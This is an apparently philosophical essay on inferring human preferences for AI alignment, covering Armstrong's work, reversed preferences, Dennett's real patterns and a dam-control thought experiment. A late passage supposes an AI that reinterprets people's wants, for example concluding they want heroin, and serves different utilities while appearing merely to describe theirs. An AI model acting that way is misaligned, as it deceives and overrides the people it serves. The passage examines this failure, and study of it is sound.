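The commenter who compared agents to hockey teams also argued against Armstrong that an AI should find it useful to think of agents as having preferences, because this helps predict how they will change their plans when they learn something new. Suppose a woman walks to the station every weekday. One observer records only the walk, while another records that she wants to get to her office and believes that the train is the quickest way. When she hears that the trains aren't running, only the second observer has a reason to expect her to look for a bus. A computer with no human sympathies would also predict better with the second observer's description.

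This argument works well for systems that revise their plans, but not for Alexander's robot, which has no plans. An observer who had the woman's complete policy could look up her response to the news, but one without enough memory to store the policy would need a shorter description of it.

In *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, Armstrong (2019) distinguishes two reasons to attribute preferences to an agent. One is to predict what it will do, which is the purpose of Dennett's intentional stance. The other is to find out what the agent prefers so that we can satisfy it. Armstrong thinks the division that works best for prediction may not work best for finding preferences. Suppose a shop predicts a customer's purchases best by separating the items on his list from the things he picks up near the till. Neither group isolates his preferences, because both also depend on his habits and the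 shop's layout.

Armstrong also explains why guessing what people want seems to help us predict them. We use our own minds as models of theirs, and our goals evolved together with this ability, so the guesses come easily to us even though they are not simple. "Thor is angry" is an easy explanation of lightning for a human, although a full account of an angry god would be much more complicated than electromagnetism. Armstrong thinks a superintelligent AI could predict us perfectly and still conclude, without being wrong, that humans are fully rational.

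That last step goes too far, because an AI that explains everything people do as exactly what they wanted to do still needs a way to predict what they will do. It would have to store a complete policy or keep a better model elsewhere, and a model that could predict the woman's search for a bus would probably represent where she was trying to go. Armstrong is more convincing about the direction of her preference, because her search is also predicted by the reversed reading, on which she wants to avoid the office and always picks the plan that serves this goal worst.

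*Strong implication of preference uncertainty* compares this with a theory in which invisible angels push every particle exactly as general relativity predicts. That theory and general relativity make the same predictions, so no observation could favour either one, and an engineer could safely use either. The two readings of the woman also make the same predictions, but someone trying to help her would drive her to the office under one reading and keep her away from it under the other.

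A commenter on *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* thinks the problem comes from confusing preferences with the numbers that represent them. If a temperature scale gave larger numbers to colder things, heating a room would lower the number, but which of two rooms is hotter would still be an objective fact. The commenter argues that people likewise objectively like some things more than others, even if many reward functions fit their behaviour. Armstrong denies that a generic outside observer would find any specific set of preferences in us, but he is content for us to define our preferences by empathy and self-reflection.

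The temperature analogy works because heat flows from hotter things to colder ones, so we can tell which way a scale runs. The commenter suggests that feelings play the same role for preferences, since a person in agony is in a different state from a happy one. Feelings would settle the direction in many cases, but wanting and liking don't always go together, and programs such as the umbrella adviser presumably feel nothing. In those cases, we need the requirement that an agent act rationally on its preferences, which Ku's rule uses to exclude the reversed reading.

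### Dennett's real patterns

In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) takes a position between the view that beliefs are objects in the head and the view that they exist only in an observer's interpretation. He compares beliefs to centres of gravity, which nobody could find by cutting an object open but which physicists have good reason to use. He counts a pattern in data as real if some description of the data is shorter than a list of every item, even if nobody ever thinks of that description.

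He illustrates this with a picture of 900 dots arranged in black and white bars, with errors scattered through it. Listing every dot takes 900 bits. If the bars are described instead, only the errors need to be listed. With the most efficient code, that takes about 73 bits if 1% of the dots are wrong and about 730 if 25% are. If half the dots are wrong, listing the errors takes 900 bits, so describing the bars saves nothing and the pattern is no longer there.

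Dennett also describes a system whose every step is known. The Game of Life is a grid of cells that switch on and off by one rule, which depends only on a cell's state and how many of its eight neighbours are on. In principle, a pattern of trillions of cells could work as a chess-playing computer. An observer could predict the whole grid by applying the rule to every cell, without noticing the chess. A second observer, who recognised that the cells were playing chess, could usually predict the next move by working out what a good player would do. Dennett holds that the second observer has found a real pattern, which includes the attempt to achieve checkmate.

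But more than one pattern can be real. Dennett imagines two people, Jones and Brown, who bet on the next dot in a series. Jones uses a simple pattern and accepts many errors, while Brown uses a complicated one and is wrong only 5% of the time. Both can get rich, because Jones has less to calculate and so can make more bets.

The same can happen when Jones and Brown interpret a woman called Ella. They agree about most of her beliefs and desires but sometimes make different predictions. Each is right in some of these cases and dismisses the failures as noise. The philosopher Donald Davidson compared rival interpretations to Fahrenheit and Celsius, which describe the same temperatures. Dennett thinks the disagreement can be more serious, because Jones and Brown expect different events. Even so, there may be no deeper fact that makes one of them right, and the choice would then be "up to the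 observer". He still rejects interpretations that can be defended only with increasingly far-fetched excuses.

Dennett's observers choose for practical reasons, such as how dangerous errors are and how much calculation they can do. His view supports the claim that labelling depends on purpose, but not the claim that it expresses a view about what deserves to be served. It fits the rat that presses a lever for food it refuses, because "the rat has a habit" and "the rat likes pressing" could both describe real patterns. It doesn't help with reversed preferences, since a reversed reading shortens the description of someone's behaviour almost as much as the ordinary one.

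### Two observers at a dam

We can test whether values affect labels by imagining two observers who have different values but the same scientific standards, data, and rules for applying each label. If they would still assign different labels, values are affecting the result.

Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people disagree about rationality, but this test can't be applied to it because the experimenters didn't first get the participants to agree on standards. They also cite research in which people's judgements of their own values changed with the order of the questions. This shows that such judgements are unstable, but the change came from the order of the questions, which isn't a value.

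Suppose a program controls a dam with a main gate and a spare one. It forecasts the river's flow, scores every possible water level, and sets the main gate to get the highest expected score. It also opens the main gate fully for ten minutes at noon each day. A farmer wants the water to stay in the reservoir, and an angler wants the river to run fast. They agree in advance to call something a preference only if the program will pursue it another way when the usual way fails.

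| Part of the program | What both observers find | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Flow forecast | It changes with the readings from a river gauge and matches the later flow | Belief |
| Scores for water levels | If the main gate jams, the program uses the spare gate to reach the level with the best score | Preference |
| Noon opening | If the main gate jams at noon, the program leaves the spare gate shut | Routine |

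The angler might wish that the program's goal were a fast river, but this gives him no reason to read the table differently. In this case, the labels depend on a shared standard, not on either man's values.

Now suppose the program opens the spare gate on a third of the days when the main gate jams at noon. The rule didn't set a minimum for how often the program had to find another route, so the farmer might call the noon opening a routine and the angler might call it a preference. If they are honest, both will report that their rule doesn't determine the label. Their values will decide it only if they insist on choosing one, and they could have prevented this by setting a minimum before they looked.

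The farmer and the angler can also agree on every label and still disagree about whether to delete the noon opening. The farmer would want to delete it even if the program turned out to strongly prefer opening at noon.

### From finding a utility to serving it

Suppose a man compulsively gets up twenty times a night to check that his front door is locked, and wishes he could stop. Scientists who know every step of his brain's computation might find that the urge starts only when he sees the door, and they could then call it a habit. Or they might find that he makes plans in order to check, drives home from work to do it, and gives up other things he wants. By most of the tests, checking would then be part of his utility function.

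It doesn't follow that his friends should help him check. Suppose a night of checking has a utility of 5 for him and a night of unbroken sleep has a utility of 3, and a treatment would lower the utility of checking to 0. He would then sleep instead of checking, which makes each night worse by 2 according to his present utilities and better by 3 according to the utilities he would have after treatment. Both calculations are correct, but his friends can't use them to decide which utilities should count.

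Hume's gap does apply here. To decide what to do, the friends need a premise about what people should get, such as what they now want most, what they would want after careful thought, or whatever would make their lives go best. These premises can lead to different decisions about the same man, and the friends could not choose between them by learning more facts about his brain.

Calling a behaviour a "habit" doesn't settle whether it is worth protecting either. Someone may treasure a morning walk that began as a habit and that he now takes without thinking, and his friends might have good reason to protect it.

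Armstrong considers using regret to separate biases from values. If we assume that people's expressed regret is accurate, the man's regret about his nights counts against the checking. But in *Normative assumptions*, Armstrong warns that without a complicated account of when to trust regret, we would again struggle to distinguish biases from real values. He suggests asking people whether their regret in a given situation is likely to be genuine. He also warns that a machine built simply to minimise regret might discourage people from attempting anything difficult. Even if the man's regret is genuine, his friends still need a reason to favour it over his urge to check.

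In the comments on *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, one reader describes an AI that decides a person doesn't want coffee and drinks it only because of some limitation. The same reasoning could lead an AI to decide that people want heroin, because they would act as if they wanted it after trying it, and that avoiding it is a mistake. Each explanation can fit everything the person does now. Calling an action a "mistake" can mean that it fails to serve the person's present utilities or that those utilities are bad for the person. An AI that confused these meanings could start serving different utilities while appearing only to describe the person's existing ones more accurately.

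Much research on AI avoids the further step by defining human values as preferences, an approach from decision theory and rational choice theory. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that preferences do not adequately represent human values. If the paper is right, a complete and accurate list of the man's utilities would still leave out some of what his friends need to know.
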